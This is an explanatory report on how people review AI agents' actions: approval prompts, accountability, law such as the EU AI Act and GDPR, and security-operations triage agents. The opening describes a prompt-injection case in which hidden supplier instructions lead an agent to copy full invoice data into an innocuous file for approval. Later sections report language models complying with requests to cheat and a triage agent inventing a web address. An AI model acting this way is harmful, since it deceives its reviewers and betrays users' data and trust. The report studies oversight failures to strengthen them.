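Letting each prompt cover more actions reduces the number of prompts. It can also make each prompt more informative, because some harmful actions look harmless on their own. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example where a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals from a set of invoices. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice data into a file called "report.csv". The agent then asks permission to send this file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so even a reviewer who reads the whole request may find nothing wrong.

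Hossain and colleagues tested how much reviewers benefit from seeing more. They divided 80 volunteers into four groups, each with a different prompt. Every participant judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe:

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Sound requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
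| Those details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from adding information. Organising it around the consequence may have helped further, but the difference between the last two groups was small enough to be due to chance. Reviewers in those two groups also took at least twice as long as those who saw only a short description. A clerk with 200 requests a day would spend more than two hours reading the full logs, compared with 54 minutes for the short descriptions. Participants made only 12 decisions each, so the experiment did not test whether people would keep reading the longer prompts after several hundred.

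Combining requests can make time for the longer prompts. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that an agent finish a logical unit of work and then show all the changes together. If the payment agent groups its 200 daily payments into ten batches of 20, the clerk is interrupted ten times a day. If 2% of payments are wrong and the errors are independent, about a third of the batches will contain at least one error, so prompts that need action are no longer rare. The clerk may also notice patterns that are hard to see in single prompts, such as two payments for the same invoice.

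Batching payments doesn't reduce the amount to check. If each payment needs a minute, a batch of 20 needs 20 minutes, and a clerk who spends two minutes on it gives each payment six seconds. One click can release all 20 payments, including any wrong ones. If the clerk can only accept or reject the whole batch, stopping one bad payment also delays up to 19 good ones, which gives the clerk a reason to approve the batch when in doubt. Mitchell and colleagues don't test in their position paper whether people catch more errors in batches than in single requests.

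Approving a plan brings a different problem, because the plan doesn't contain the specific values the agent will enter later. People seem more willing to challenge plans, however. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users rejected 39% of plans but only 3% of individual requests, and sees this as a sign of closer scrutiny. Part of the gap may arise because a plan contains more to object to. If users objected to each step of a ten-step plan 3% of the time, independently, they would reject about 26% of such plans without examining any step more closely.

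A broad approval can also leave it unclear what the agent is allowed to do. When Anthropic examined the dangerous actions that its automated check had let through, it found that the check had usually detected the danger but was wrong about what the user had agreed to. For example, an instruction to "clean up" a set of proposed code changes did not authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history. Similarly, a clerk might approve a plan to pay all outstanding invoices before the agent finds that one supplier has a new bank account. Unless the company requires separate approval for such a change, the agent may treat the clerk's earlier click as permission to pay the new account.

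## How responsibility shifts, and what the law asks of reviewers

If the agent treats that earlier click as permission and pays a fraudster, several people have contributed to the loss. The clerk approved the plan, a manager decided what the agent could do without asking, and a software company built the agent. Each could expect another to catch the mistake. How a company divides responsibility therefore affects how carefully people check, as well as who takes the blame.

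### When several people share a check

People often do less when they know someone else could act, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. Suppose a company requires two clerks to approve every payment. If each catches 60% of the wrong payments and they work independently, together they catch 84%. But if each relies on the other and catches only 35%, together they catch about 58%, slightly fewer than one careful clerk working alone.

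In *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and colleagues compared students who flew a flight simulator alone with students who flew it in pairs. The pairs were just as likely to miss events that the automated aid failed to announce and to follow its wrong instructions. Diffusion of responsibility could explain this, but two people who both trust the aid can also make the same mistake while trying hard.

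### Which kinds of accountability help

People are accountable when they expect to have to explain their decisions to someone. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested how accountability affected students using a simulator. Students made fewer omission and commission errors when they were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. Accountability for responding quickly or keeping the target centred did not reduce these errors. A clerk whose manager asks only how many payments went out today is accountable for speed.

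The results for professionals are less encouraging. Mosier and colleagues found that making airline pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more and make fewer errors, but the researchers had not assigned that feeling at random, so these pilots may have been more conscientious to begin with.

Accountability may matter most when a system is often wrong. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes an experiment in which 52 students identified targets in simulated combat. Students whose aid was right 60% of the time made more errors than those whose aid was right 80% of the time, but this difference disappeared among students who were accountable.

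Accountability usually helps most when people learn of it before they decide and don't know what their audience thinks, according to a review by Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock cited in Wilkins (2019), *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*. If they do know, they may try to please the audience. *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, by Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla, similarly notes that anticipating someone else's preferences can make decisions worse. For example, a clerk who must justify every delay to an impatient manager has a reason to approve doubtful payments.

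### What people ask machines to do

Delegating a task to a machine can also change what people are willing to ask for. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, ran 13 experiments on this. In one, 597 people watched ten die rolls and earned one cent for each point reported, so they could earn more by reporting a higher number than the die showed. Some reported the rolls themselves, while others instructed a machine to do it:

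| How participants handled the reports | Share who chose honesty |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| Gave the machine an explicit rule for each number | About 75% |
| Chose example data to train the machine | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

Köbis and colleagues attribute the pattern to vague instructions. Someone who turns a dial towards profit can benefit from a lie without having to state it explicitly. Only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, which probably lowered the last figure. But the pattern remained when the researchers measured how much people cheated.

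In later experiments, participants wrote instructions in ordinary language for a person or a language model. In the die-roll task, they were not significantly more likely to ask the machine to cheat than the person, and in an income tax reporting task the difference was small. But Köbis and colleagues found that the models complied more often. People carried out roughly 25% to 40% of instructions to cheat as much as possible, even though refusing cost them money, while the models carried out about 60% in the tax task and 95% in the die-roll task. The experiments used models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so newer ones may behave differently. Adding an explicit ban on misreporting to the end of the user's instructions reduced cheating more than general reminders about honesty did.

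These experiments measured dishonesty, with only small sums at stake, and did not test how well people review an agent's work. But they suggest that replacing an employee with an agent can remove an informal check. If a manager tells an accounts assistant to make this quarter's costs look lower, the assistant may refuse to record an invoice under the wrong date. An agent may comply, which leaves the clerk who approves its work as the only person who could object, and the clerk may not know what the manager asked for.

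### The nearest human takes the blame

That clerk may also take the blame if someone discovers the false date. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that when a complex automated system fails, people often blame the nearest human operator, even if that person had little control over it. The operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

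One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, but managers had known for weeks about problems with the pipe where the accident began and had kept the reactor running.

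Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots responded to a stall by raising the nose when they should have lowered it. News reports concentrated on the pilots' confusion and gave less attention to the sensors, which Airbus already knew could ice up and had begun to replace on other planes. Elish argues that computers had taken over much of the flying while the pilots kept nearly all the responsibility.

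Operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s, a software fault in the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave several patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. Elish points out that investigators had spent months tracing the fault before the accidents became widely known, and that the technicians could not have seen it. Her cases show how operators can come to be blamed, but not how often this happens. She studied public perceptions of blame, mainly in the United States, and did not examine legal liability in detail.

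Some operators who are blamed for an automated system's failure did make a serious mistake. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona after its software misidentified her and while its safety driver was looking down. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She was partly to blame, because she could have watched the road. But Uber had given her the kind of monitoring job in which people's attention often lapses. It had also disabled the car's built-in safety features, which might have stopped the car, while its own software was driving.

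### What makes blame fair

The Straits Times' *Why it’s hard for humans to have the final say over AI* applies Elish's idea to offices, where companies increasingly ask experienced staff to sign off on work done by AI. It argues that blaming the person who made the final decision may be unfair if the company did not design the job to deal with the speed of AI and people's tendency to trust it. Before blaming a reviewer, a company should be able to show that the reviewer had four things:

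| What the reviewer needs | What this means for a clerk approving payments |
|---|---|
| Time | Enough minutes to make the required checks on each payment |
| Information | Evidence from outside the agent, such as the account the supplier used before |
| Competence | Knowledge of how invoice fraud works and where the agent tends to fail |
| Authority | The power to stop a payment without being punished for the delay |

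A company that sends one clerk 200 payments a day and requires a five-minute check on each is asking for almost 17 hours of work a day. If the clerk misses a forged invoice, the company bears responsibility because it knew or should have known that it had made proper checking impossible. Its responsibility is harder to see if it gives the clerk enough time but rewards quick approvals.

A reviewer who has all four may deserve blame. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* describes "weak" automation bias as following a system without consulting readily accessible evidence that contradicts it, and considers this plausibly negligent. In the "strong" form, people follow the system despite knowing about the contrary evidence. Whether evidence is readily accessible depends on the reviewer's workload as well as the software. A purchase order may be one click away, but a clerk with hundreds of payments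 waiting may not have time to read it.

### The EU AI Act names the bias

The European Union's AI Act includes some of these conditions in its rules for high-risk AI systems. Article 14 requires providers, the companies that develop a system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Reviewers must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Providers must also enable reviewers to remain aware of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe the Act is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias.

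Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article sets a minimum review time per case, although "support" could include enough staff.

These duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amending law has postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for systems that the Act lists by use, including credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

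The list of high-risk uses covers systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness, except those that detect financial fraud. A loan agent that scores personal applicants will therefore normally be high-risk, but this heading does not cover an agent that assesses loans to companies, matches supplier invoices or only looks for fraudulent transactions. Most payment and security agents will probably fall outside Article 14, even though their reviewers are prone to the same errors.

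Providers can also avoid the high-risk rules for some listed uses if they judge that the system poses no significant risk, for example because it only prepares work for a person. Laux and Ruschemeier object that a person may follow a system meant only to support their decision. This exemption matters less for credit scoring, because the Act always treats a listed system as high-risk if it profiles individuals.

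### Why awareness is not enough

The experiments give little reason to think that awareness alone protects people. The pilots who acted on a false fire warning knew they should confirm it, and telling Skitka's students to verify the aid's instructions made no significant difference.

Laux and Ruschemeier warn that providers may treat Article 14 as a duty to display a notice. Under that reading, the provider of a loan agent could comply by showing "Be aware of automation bias" above the approve button, but clerks would soon stop reading it. They argue that providers should have to take measures that reduce the bias, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective. This is an interpretation, and a court could read the clause on automation bias more narrowly because it mentions only awareness.

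Laux and Ruschemeier also argue that the Act places the duty on the wrong party. The provider controls the screen and the instructions, but the bank that uses the system sets each clerk's caseload, decides how to train clerks and chooses whether to reward speed. They think courts could read Article 26 as requiring deployers to address automation bias too, because the support reviewers need depends partly on the bias Article 14 describes.

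It would be difficult to prove that either company had broken the rule. One wrong approval does not show automation bias, because a careful clerk can also make a mistake. Investigators would need to find a pattern across many decisions and know which ones were wrong. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that experts could examine the working conditions and the times recorded for each decision. If the records showed that a clerk approved 100 loans in ten minutes, that would be good evidence that the clerk had not read the applications, but it would not show whether the provider's design or the bank's targets were to blame.

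A rule that targets only over-reliance could encourage the opposite error. A provider might make its system overstate its uncertainty so that clerks reject more of its recommendations. The provider would look cautious, while the bank and the applicants who should have received loans would be worse off. Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the technical standards for the Act refer to current research on how people work with AI, including research on under-reliance.

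### When a human signature does not count

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The article allows exceptions when the decision is necessary for a contract, when the law authorises it or when the person explicitly consents. A lender that relies on the contract or consent exception must still let the person ask for human intervention and contest the decision.

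A lender might try to avoid Article 22 by having a clerk approve every automated result. The EU Court of Justice limited this option in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only produced the score and that the bank made the decision. The Court ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it.

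Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a company could meet the AI Act's requirements for human oversight and still make an automated decision under Article 22. For example, a bank could train its clerks and let them override a credit score, but if they refuse almost everyone with a low score, the score may determine the outcome. A high rate of agreement does not prove this, since the clerks may agree with the score because it is accurate. To show that the clerks make the decisions, the bank would need evidence that they consider other information and that it sometimes changes what they decide.

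In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 to make clear that a company can automate a decision necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it.

### Financial regulators in Singapore and the United States

Financial regulators tend to focus on how an institution manages risk. In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, consulted on guidelines for managing AI risk. The draft asked institutions to assess each use of AI by its impact, its complexity and how heavily they rely on it. MAS guidelines are not legally binding, but MAS can consider how well an institution follows them when assessing its risk.

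Under the guidelines, institutions should match their controls to the risk, according to *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, a Business Times opinion article by an executive at the database company MongoDB. The article adds that MAS's Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime Framework gives more detailed guidance on authorising and recording an agent's actions and on when to pass them to a person. A bank following this approach might require approval for a large transfer to a new recipient but let the agent assemble documents by itself. The article argues that a bank should be able to explain which risk each human check controls.

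In 2011, the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued guidance on model risk, SR 11-7, in which they asked banks to subject their models to "effective challenge", meaning critical review by objective, informed people who can get a model changed. According to the guidance, effective challenge depends on the reviewers' incentives, competence and influence. These conditions resemble those that make blame fair, but they concern the specialists who test a model before and during its use. A clerk who approves one payment at a time is not in a position to challenge the whole system.

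US bank regulators replaced this guidance in April 2026. The new version excludes generative and agentic AI, so it does not cover how banks should review an AI agent's decisions. Banks are still responsible for managing the risks of the agents they use.

### Can a human check make a bad system acceptable?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green of the University of Michigan examined 41 policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight the policies require. He argues that the requirement can do harm, because it makes a flawed system seem safe enough to use and lets the agency that chose the system and the company that sold it shift responsibility to frontline staff. Tech Policy Press' *AI efficiency can undermine accountability even with humans in the loop* similarly warns that human review can become "procedural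 theater".

Suppose a welfare agency wants to use fraud-detection software that wrongly flags many honest claimants. Without human review, the agency might have to fix the software or reject it. If the agency promises that an official will check every case, it may win approval to use the software unchanged. If the official then accepts most of the wrong flags, the promise of review has helped cause the harm.

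Green proposes that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all, and provide evidence that people can oversee it as planned. The public would then have a chance to review both the justification and the evidence before the agency adopts the system. This would move the burden of proof from the official who reviews each case to the agency that chose the software.

Defenders of human oversight reply that it fails under particular conditions, which institutions can change. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), Sarah Sterz and colleagues argue that overseers need enough power over the system, access to the relevant information, self-control and intentions that suit their role. Research on approval prompts supports part of this argument. In an experiment by Hossain and colleagues, reviewers approved 55% of unsafe requests when they saw a short description,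 and 24% when they saw fuller information organised around the action's consequences. That is a large improvement, but reviewers still approved many unsafe requests, and the experiment did not test whether the benefit would last.

Another argument for human review is that it can be useful even if it rarely stops an error. The Business Times notes that a bank may need it for audit or accountability. A named official can also hear an appeal and consider facts that the software never received. People may refuse improper instructions that a machine would carry out, as many participants did in experiments by Köbis and colleagues. None of these benefits shows that the official will catch the software's mistakes, so an agency that uses this argument still needs other evidence that the software is safe.

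Green and his critics agree that an institution should test whether its reviewers can do the job, but they differ more over what should happen if the reviewers fail. A defender of oversight might give the reviewers better information and more time, then test them again. Green's approach would also require the institution to reconsider whether it should use the software at all. Improving the review makes sense if the software is accurate enough to be worth keeping. If the software wrongly accuses large numbers of people, even reviewers who catch 80% of its mistakes will leave many people wrongly accused.

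## Deference in security decisions

Security teams hear far more about an agent's false alarms than about the attacks it misses. People whom a fraud detector wrongly accuses can complain and appeal, but an attacker whom a security agent wrongly clears keeps quiet. This makes it hard for security teams to know how much to trust the agent.

### How an agent triages an alert

A security operations centre (SOC) is a team that watches an organisation's computers and networks for attacks. Detection software sends the team alerts, most of them about harmless activity. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements from one SOC where about one in 10,000 daily alerts was linked to a real attack.

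Suppose an employee's account logs in from London and, twenty minutes later, from Singapore. Security software raises an "impossible traveller" alert that lists the account, the times and the two internet addresses. An AI agent looks up who owns the addresses and searches the account's recent logins. If the Singapore address belongs to a service the company uses to route staff internet traffic, the agent closes the alert. Otherwise it escalates the alert to a human analyst with a summary and a few log entries. The analyst reads that summary, but may see a closed alert only as a line in a long list.

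In an interview for Thurner, Jost and colleagues' *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), the security chief of a firm with more than 150,000 employees described using a language model to triage this type of alert. Another manager's model kept flagging the nightly backups as possible data theft, a mistake staff could recognise as soon as they read the alert. If the model had instead dismissed a real theft as a backup, staff would have had no reason to investigate.

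### Why a wrongly closed alert stays hidden

Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, measured both kinds of mistake. They replayed four days of recorded activity from a network under attack and gave five agent designs the same 1,247 alerts, of which 225 came from the attack. Each agent could search the surrounding logs before it closed or escalated an alert. All five used GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025.

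The most successful design still closed 91 (40.4%) of the attack alerts. Its reported scores imply that it escalated about 135 alerts, only one of which was harmless. An analyst who judged the agent by those alerts would think it was almost perfect.

Tsegai and colleagues then built their own system in which separate agents gather evidence, challenge the proposed decision and make the final one. It missed only 3.1% of the attack alerts, but its scores imply about 12 false alarms. Although it was the better system, it would have looked slightly worse to an analyst who saw only the escalated alerts.

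The 40.4% is a share of attack alerts, not of attacks that would go unnoticed. Nearly all the attack alerts came from two kinds of scanning, which produce many similar alerts, so a team that received 60% of them would probably have discovered the attacker. Only two alerts came from the more dangerous step of gaining extra privileges on a computer, too few to show how well the agents handle that step.

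The agents often made these mistakes after a search found nothing. One design closed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches returned no records, compared with 30.3% when at least one search returned a record. Four of the five designs also found fewer records before closing an alert than before escalating one, although a closed alert may get no further review.

Spot checks can take a long time to reveal that an agent is dismissing real attacks. If one alert in 10,000 relates to an attack, a team that receives 600 alerts a day will get one about every 17 days. Suppose the team's agent wrongly closes 40% of these attack alerts, and an analyst reviews 60 closed alerts a day, chosen at random. The analyst will come across a wrongly closed attack about once every 14 months. Until then, the analyst will see only alerts that the agent was right to close. The analyst may also miss the attack when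 it does appear, because people tend to overlook rare targets.

### An agent in a working security centre

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes how analysts responded to an AI agent when handling real security alerts. During a 14-month study, two doctoral students worked as analysts in a university's security operations center and built a triage agent. The agent searched logs and other records, then drafted a report with a verdict and a recommended action. It could not change anything in the university's systems, so an analyst had to close each alert's ticket. Six of the more experienced analysts used the agent on 108 tickets between late April and the end of July 2026.

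The analysts reused most of what the agent wrote. The median score for how closely their wording matched the agent's was 96.7%, although a report written from scratch would still score about 50% because it describes the same incident. They were more selective about the agent's judgement, keeping its verdict on 72 tickets (67%) and its recommended action on 74 (69%). Banstola and colleagues see this as a sign that the analysts did not trust the agent blindly.

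The direction of the changes is less reassuring. The paper's counts imply the following:

| Agent's verdict | Tickets | Analyst kept it | Analyst made it less serious | Analyst made it more serious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 38 | 38 | Not possible | 0 |
| Uncertain | 40 | 12 | 26 | 2 |
| Malicious | 30 | 22 | 8 | Not possible |

The analysts accepted every benign verdict and never added an action that the agent had not recommended. They may have checked the agent's warnings more closely than its benign verdicts. Or the benign verdicts may all have been right, and the agent too cautious about the rest. Some evidence supports the second explanation. Fifteen of the 26 uncertain cases that analysts closed as benign involved the same alert, about a tool for making a computer reachable from the internet. The analysts knew that students often run such tools on their own devices, but the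 agent lacked this information. However, nobody independently reinvestigated the tickets, so the study cannot show which explanation is right.

One analyst asked the agent where a suspicious web address had come from and found that the agent had invented it. This shows that the analyst was paying attention, but not how many errors the group missed.

Analysts made little use of the agent until it began attaching screenshots of the pages it had consulted. They used it for 1.4% of tickets in the first four weeks and 47.9% in the last four, though other improvements during that time may have contributed. Banstola and colleagues explain that the model could misdescribe a search result but could not produce the image, which came from the source itself. The screenshots gave analysts better evidence of what each search had returned, but did not show whether the agent had searched in the right places.

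Two of the three heaviest users closed tickets in a median of 9.9 and 7.6 minutes. They estimated that tickets took them 10 to 20 minutes and about 15 minutes, respectively, by hand. The third reported saving time, but the recorded times showed no clear saving. Towards the end, one analyst said, "I don't work tickets without the Companion" (the researchers' name for the agent). The analysts used it at their own risk, which may have kept them careful. Banstola and colleagues note that trust could change if managers formally approved it.

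### What analysts ask for and what they fear

Earlier tools made fewer decisions for analysts to defer to. *LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) examined 3,090 queries that 45 analysts at the security company eSentire sent to GPT-4 between May 2023 and March 2024. The analysts mostly wanted help interpreting technical data, such as commands found in logs, or improving their writing. Singh and colleagues concluded that the analysts used the model to make sense of evidence and kept the important decisions for themselves.

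This was partly because the tool gave GPT-4 no access to the company's security systems, so it could not investigate an alert on its own. The researchers also studied what analysts asked but not whether they checked the answers. An explanation can settle a case as firmly as a verdict, since an analyst who asks what a command does and reads that it installs a routine update will probably close the alert.

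Thurner and colleagues interviewed 25 SOC practitioners from 17 organisations between January 2025 and April 2026. The practitioners rated over-reliance highest among five risks of language models, which included false output and data leaks. One security chief described the change as "We went from chasing ghosts to missed attacks." The practitioners feared over-reliance because a missed attack can let an intruder into the network, while a false alarm wastes time.

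A few of the practitioners interviewed admitted that they did not always verify a model's output. One manager expected the habit to spread gradually, as people who trust a model in daily life skip one review at work, then another, until the model is making decisions without anyone having agreed to it. The interviews record what practitioners believe and don't measure how often they miss attacks. The researchers also chose the five risks and said over-reliance "may reduce necessary human oversight", which may have made it seem more important.

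Most of the practitioners thought models should err towards false alarms and leave the final check to people. This would help only if people kept reading the alerts. A team that escalates twice as many alerts with the same staff has half as much time to review each one.

In *Automation Bias and Complacency in Security Operation Centers* (2024), Jack Tilbury and Stephen Flowerday screened 599 articles and reviewed 48 of them. They warned that as SOCs automate more, analysts could stop looking for evidence that confirms or contradicts the automated output. Their review grouped the articles by theme, so it gives good reasons to expect automation bias but does not measure how common it is.

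In a survey described in ISC2's *Rethinking AI Impact on Cybersecurity Roles* (2026), 63% of security staff reported spending more time reviewing or validating AI output, and 65% reported spending more time deciding when to trust it. These answers don't show whether the checks caught anything, but they suggest that supervising an agent takes up part of the time it saves.

### Routine tasks and hard ones

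*LLMs in Cybersecurity* (Pekaric, Zech and Mattson, 2025) compared 11 master's students who worked unaided with 10 who could use a language model. Help Net Security covered the research in September 2025 in *LLMs can boost cybersecurity decisions, but not for everyone*, reporting that language models helped people with routine security tasks but sometimes misled them on hard ones.

The model seemed to help most with a legitimate email that looked suspicious. Only 18% of unaided students recognised it as legitimate, compared with 88% of those with a model. The evidence that using a model harmed performance is much weaker. The paper's text reports that in a hard task, matching defences to threats, students with a model often misapplied redundancy (keeping spare systems and copies of data). But the paper's chart shows that all of them matched redundancy with ransomware, which the text calls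 a suitable pairing. Students with a model gave inconsistent answers to another hard question, but this is weak evidence that models generally harm performance on difficult work.

Tariq (2025), in *Bridging Expertise Gaps*, tested 58 people without security expertise. With a model's help, they raised fewer false alarms when looking for phishing emails and missed fewer attacks when looking for network intrusions. They relied on the model more on complex tasks. This can be sensible when people know little about a task and the model is better at it, so heavier reliance is not by itself evidence of over-reliance. Participants also did better when they later worked alone, which suggests they had learned something from the model.

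### Reviewing AI-written code for security flaws

Developers can also let attackers in by accepting insecure code from an AI assistant. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2023), Neil Perry and colleagues describe an early experiment in which 47 people completed security-related programming tasks. Those with an assistant based on OpenAI's Codex model wrote significantly less secure code overall than those without one, and were more likely to believe that their code was secure. On an encryption task, 67% of the assisted group wrote a correct solution, compared with 79% of the unaided group. People who trusted the assistant less and put more effort into their requests wrote code with fewer vulnerabilities.

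Other experiments suggest that the effect depends on the task and the tool. In *Lost at C* (2023), Gustavo Sandoval and colleagues asked 58 students to write a shopping-list program. Students with an AI assistant introduced severe security bugs at a rate no more than 10% higher than students without one. Sanghak Oh and colleagues (2024) tested 30 professional developers with AI tools deliberately altered to suggest insecure code. Developers with a chatbot-style tool were more likely to include insecure code than those with a code-completion tool or no tool, so professional experience did not reliably protect them from bad suggestions.

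These studies used older models, and newer ones may make fewer mistakes. In 2025 the security company Veracode tested more than 100 models on 80 coding tasks and found security flaws in 45% of the code samples. Veracode sells tools for finding such flaws, so it has a commercial interest in the result. Also, no one had reviewed the code before it was tested.

In the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, reviewers fixed only 39% of the silent defects. Those were ordinary programming errors, but security flaws can be just as silent. A login page may work for every honest user and pass all its tests, yet let in an attacker who types a carefully chosen piece of text into the password box. To find the flaw, the reviewer has to think of an input that no normal user would enter.

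### Patriot and AEGIS

In the best-documented case of deference in a security decision, US Army Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing three people. A Patriot battery tracks objects in the sky by radar, and its computer classifies each one from features such as speed and course. The crew can authorise each launch or put the system in an automatic mode.

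On the night of 22–23 March, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when a Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The Patriot crew believed a missile was heading towards them and fired, killing both airmen.

The British board of inquiry found several causes. The computer's rules for recognising anti-radiation missiles were too broad. The Tornado's identification equipment, which should have marked it as friendly, had probably failed. The battery's communications equipment had not arrived, so the crew could not get a wider picture of air traffic from other units. They had about one minute to decide, and their training had focused more on general threats than on recognising false alarms. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its course changed.

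On 2 April, another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, describes the sequence in *Army of None* (2018). A Patriot system reported an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist. The launchers were on standby, a precaution after the first accident, and a commander ordered the crew to make them ready. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready. The people in charge had lost track of what the system would do next, and in this case nobody had accepted a recommendation to fire.

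A task force of the US Defense Science Board reported in 2005 that the Patriot missile defense system operated largely automatically and that the Army trained crews to trust its software. This made sense against a heavy missile attack, when people might react too slowly. But in Iraq, Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions. If the system mistook one flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would produce about four false threats alongside the nine real ones.

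Kahn and colleagues compare Patriot with AEGIS, the Navy's system for defending ships. AEGIS can also fire automatically, but the Navy gave its crews more control over the automation. According to Scharre, a ship's officers write and test rules for how the system should treat different kinds of object. They normally keep a person in charge of firing and reserve the fully automatic mode for extreme threats. Before an emergency begins, crews therefore have to think about what the automation will do.

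The comparison supports the view that an organisation's training and procedures affect how its people rely on machines. It does not prove that the Navy's approach would have saved the aircraft in 2003. Patriot crews worked on land beneath dense friendly air traffic, with less information than a warship's crew usually has.

AEGIS crews have also made terrible mistakes. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's system correctly recorded that the airliner was climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them. They should have believed the system on that point.

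Automation bias probably contributed to the Tornado's destruction, but the evidence does not show how much. The crew made a commission error, but they had little evidence that the computer was wrong. Their main way to check was to wait, which could have killed them if the missile had been real. The case against the Army is stronger because it had trained crews to trust the software, then deployed a battery without the communications that would have helped them question it. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who studied Patriot for many years, blamed an uncritical trust in automation that extended well beyond the individual operators.

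### Correct alerts at Target

During a 2013 breach, the US retailer Target failed to act on correct warnings, whereas people in the Patriot cases trusted a false one. The attackers used a password stolen from a refrigeration contractor to enter Target's network and put malicious software on its checkout terminals. They took details of about 40 million payment cards and the personal information of up to 70 million customers.

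*Bloomberg Businessweek* reported in March 2014 that Target had recently installed a detection system from the security company FireEye. On 30 November 2013, the system raised an alert about the attackers' software. Staff in Bangalore noticed the alert and notified the security centre in Minneapolis, which took no effective action. The system raised more alerts as the attackers installed new versions. Target removed the attackers' software on 15 December, three days after US officials warned the company about suspicious card activity.

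Target later said that its team had evaluated some of the activity and decided it didn't need immediate follow-up. This was under-reliance, but the decision may have been understandable. Target said it recorded a vast number of technical events every week, and the alerts reportedly identified the software only by a generic name. Nobody can judge how much these alerts should have stood out without knowing how many similar ones had been false.

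FireEye's system could also delete malicious software automatically, but according to *Bloomberg Businessweek*, Target's security team had switched that function off. Security teams often do this because they want a person to make the final decision. A mistaken deletion might have disrupted checkouts during the busiest shopping weeks of the year. In this case, automatic deletion might have stopped the theft, which continued under human review. An agent that investigated every alert could have helped Target's staff, unless it also dismissed the alerts about this theft.

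### The experiments still missing

None of the studies of security teams described here measured how many known errors in an agent's triage decisions professional analysts caught. Banstola and colleagues observed analysts without knowing which verdicts were correct, and Tsegai and colleagues knew the correct answers but tested no human reviewers. In their survey, Ndichu and colleagues found a similar gap across 87 core studies of alert screening, only a few of which provided evidence from a working SOC.

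As a first step, other analysts could reinvestigate the tickets in Banstola's study. At 15 minutes each, rechecking the 38 benign verdicts would take less than ten hours. Even if all 38 proved correct, the agent's true error rate on such verdicts could still be as high as 8%, because the sample is small.

Thurner and colleagues propose an experiment in which senior and junior analysts triage alerts under time pressure, with and without a language model. The experiment would vary whether the model showed its reasoning, its sources or its confidence. To measure omission errors, it would also have to include alerts that an agent had wrongly closed and let analysts decide which closed alerts to reopen. Asking them to judge every closed alert would remove the main reason they miss these errors at work.

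Such an experiment is difficult because attacks are rare. If one alert in 10,000 came from an attack, an analyst who checked 60 alerts a day would wait more than five months, on average, to see one. Researchers therefore have to plant attacks, but if they plant many, analysts will expect them and search more carefully. A company could partly avoid this by planting a few among real alerts over several months, which would take longer but would test analysts under their normal workload.

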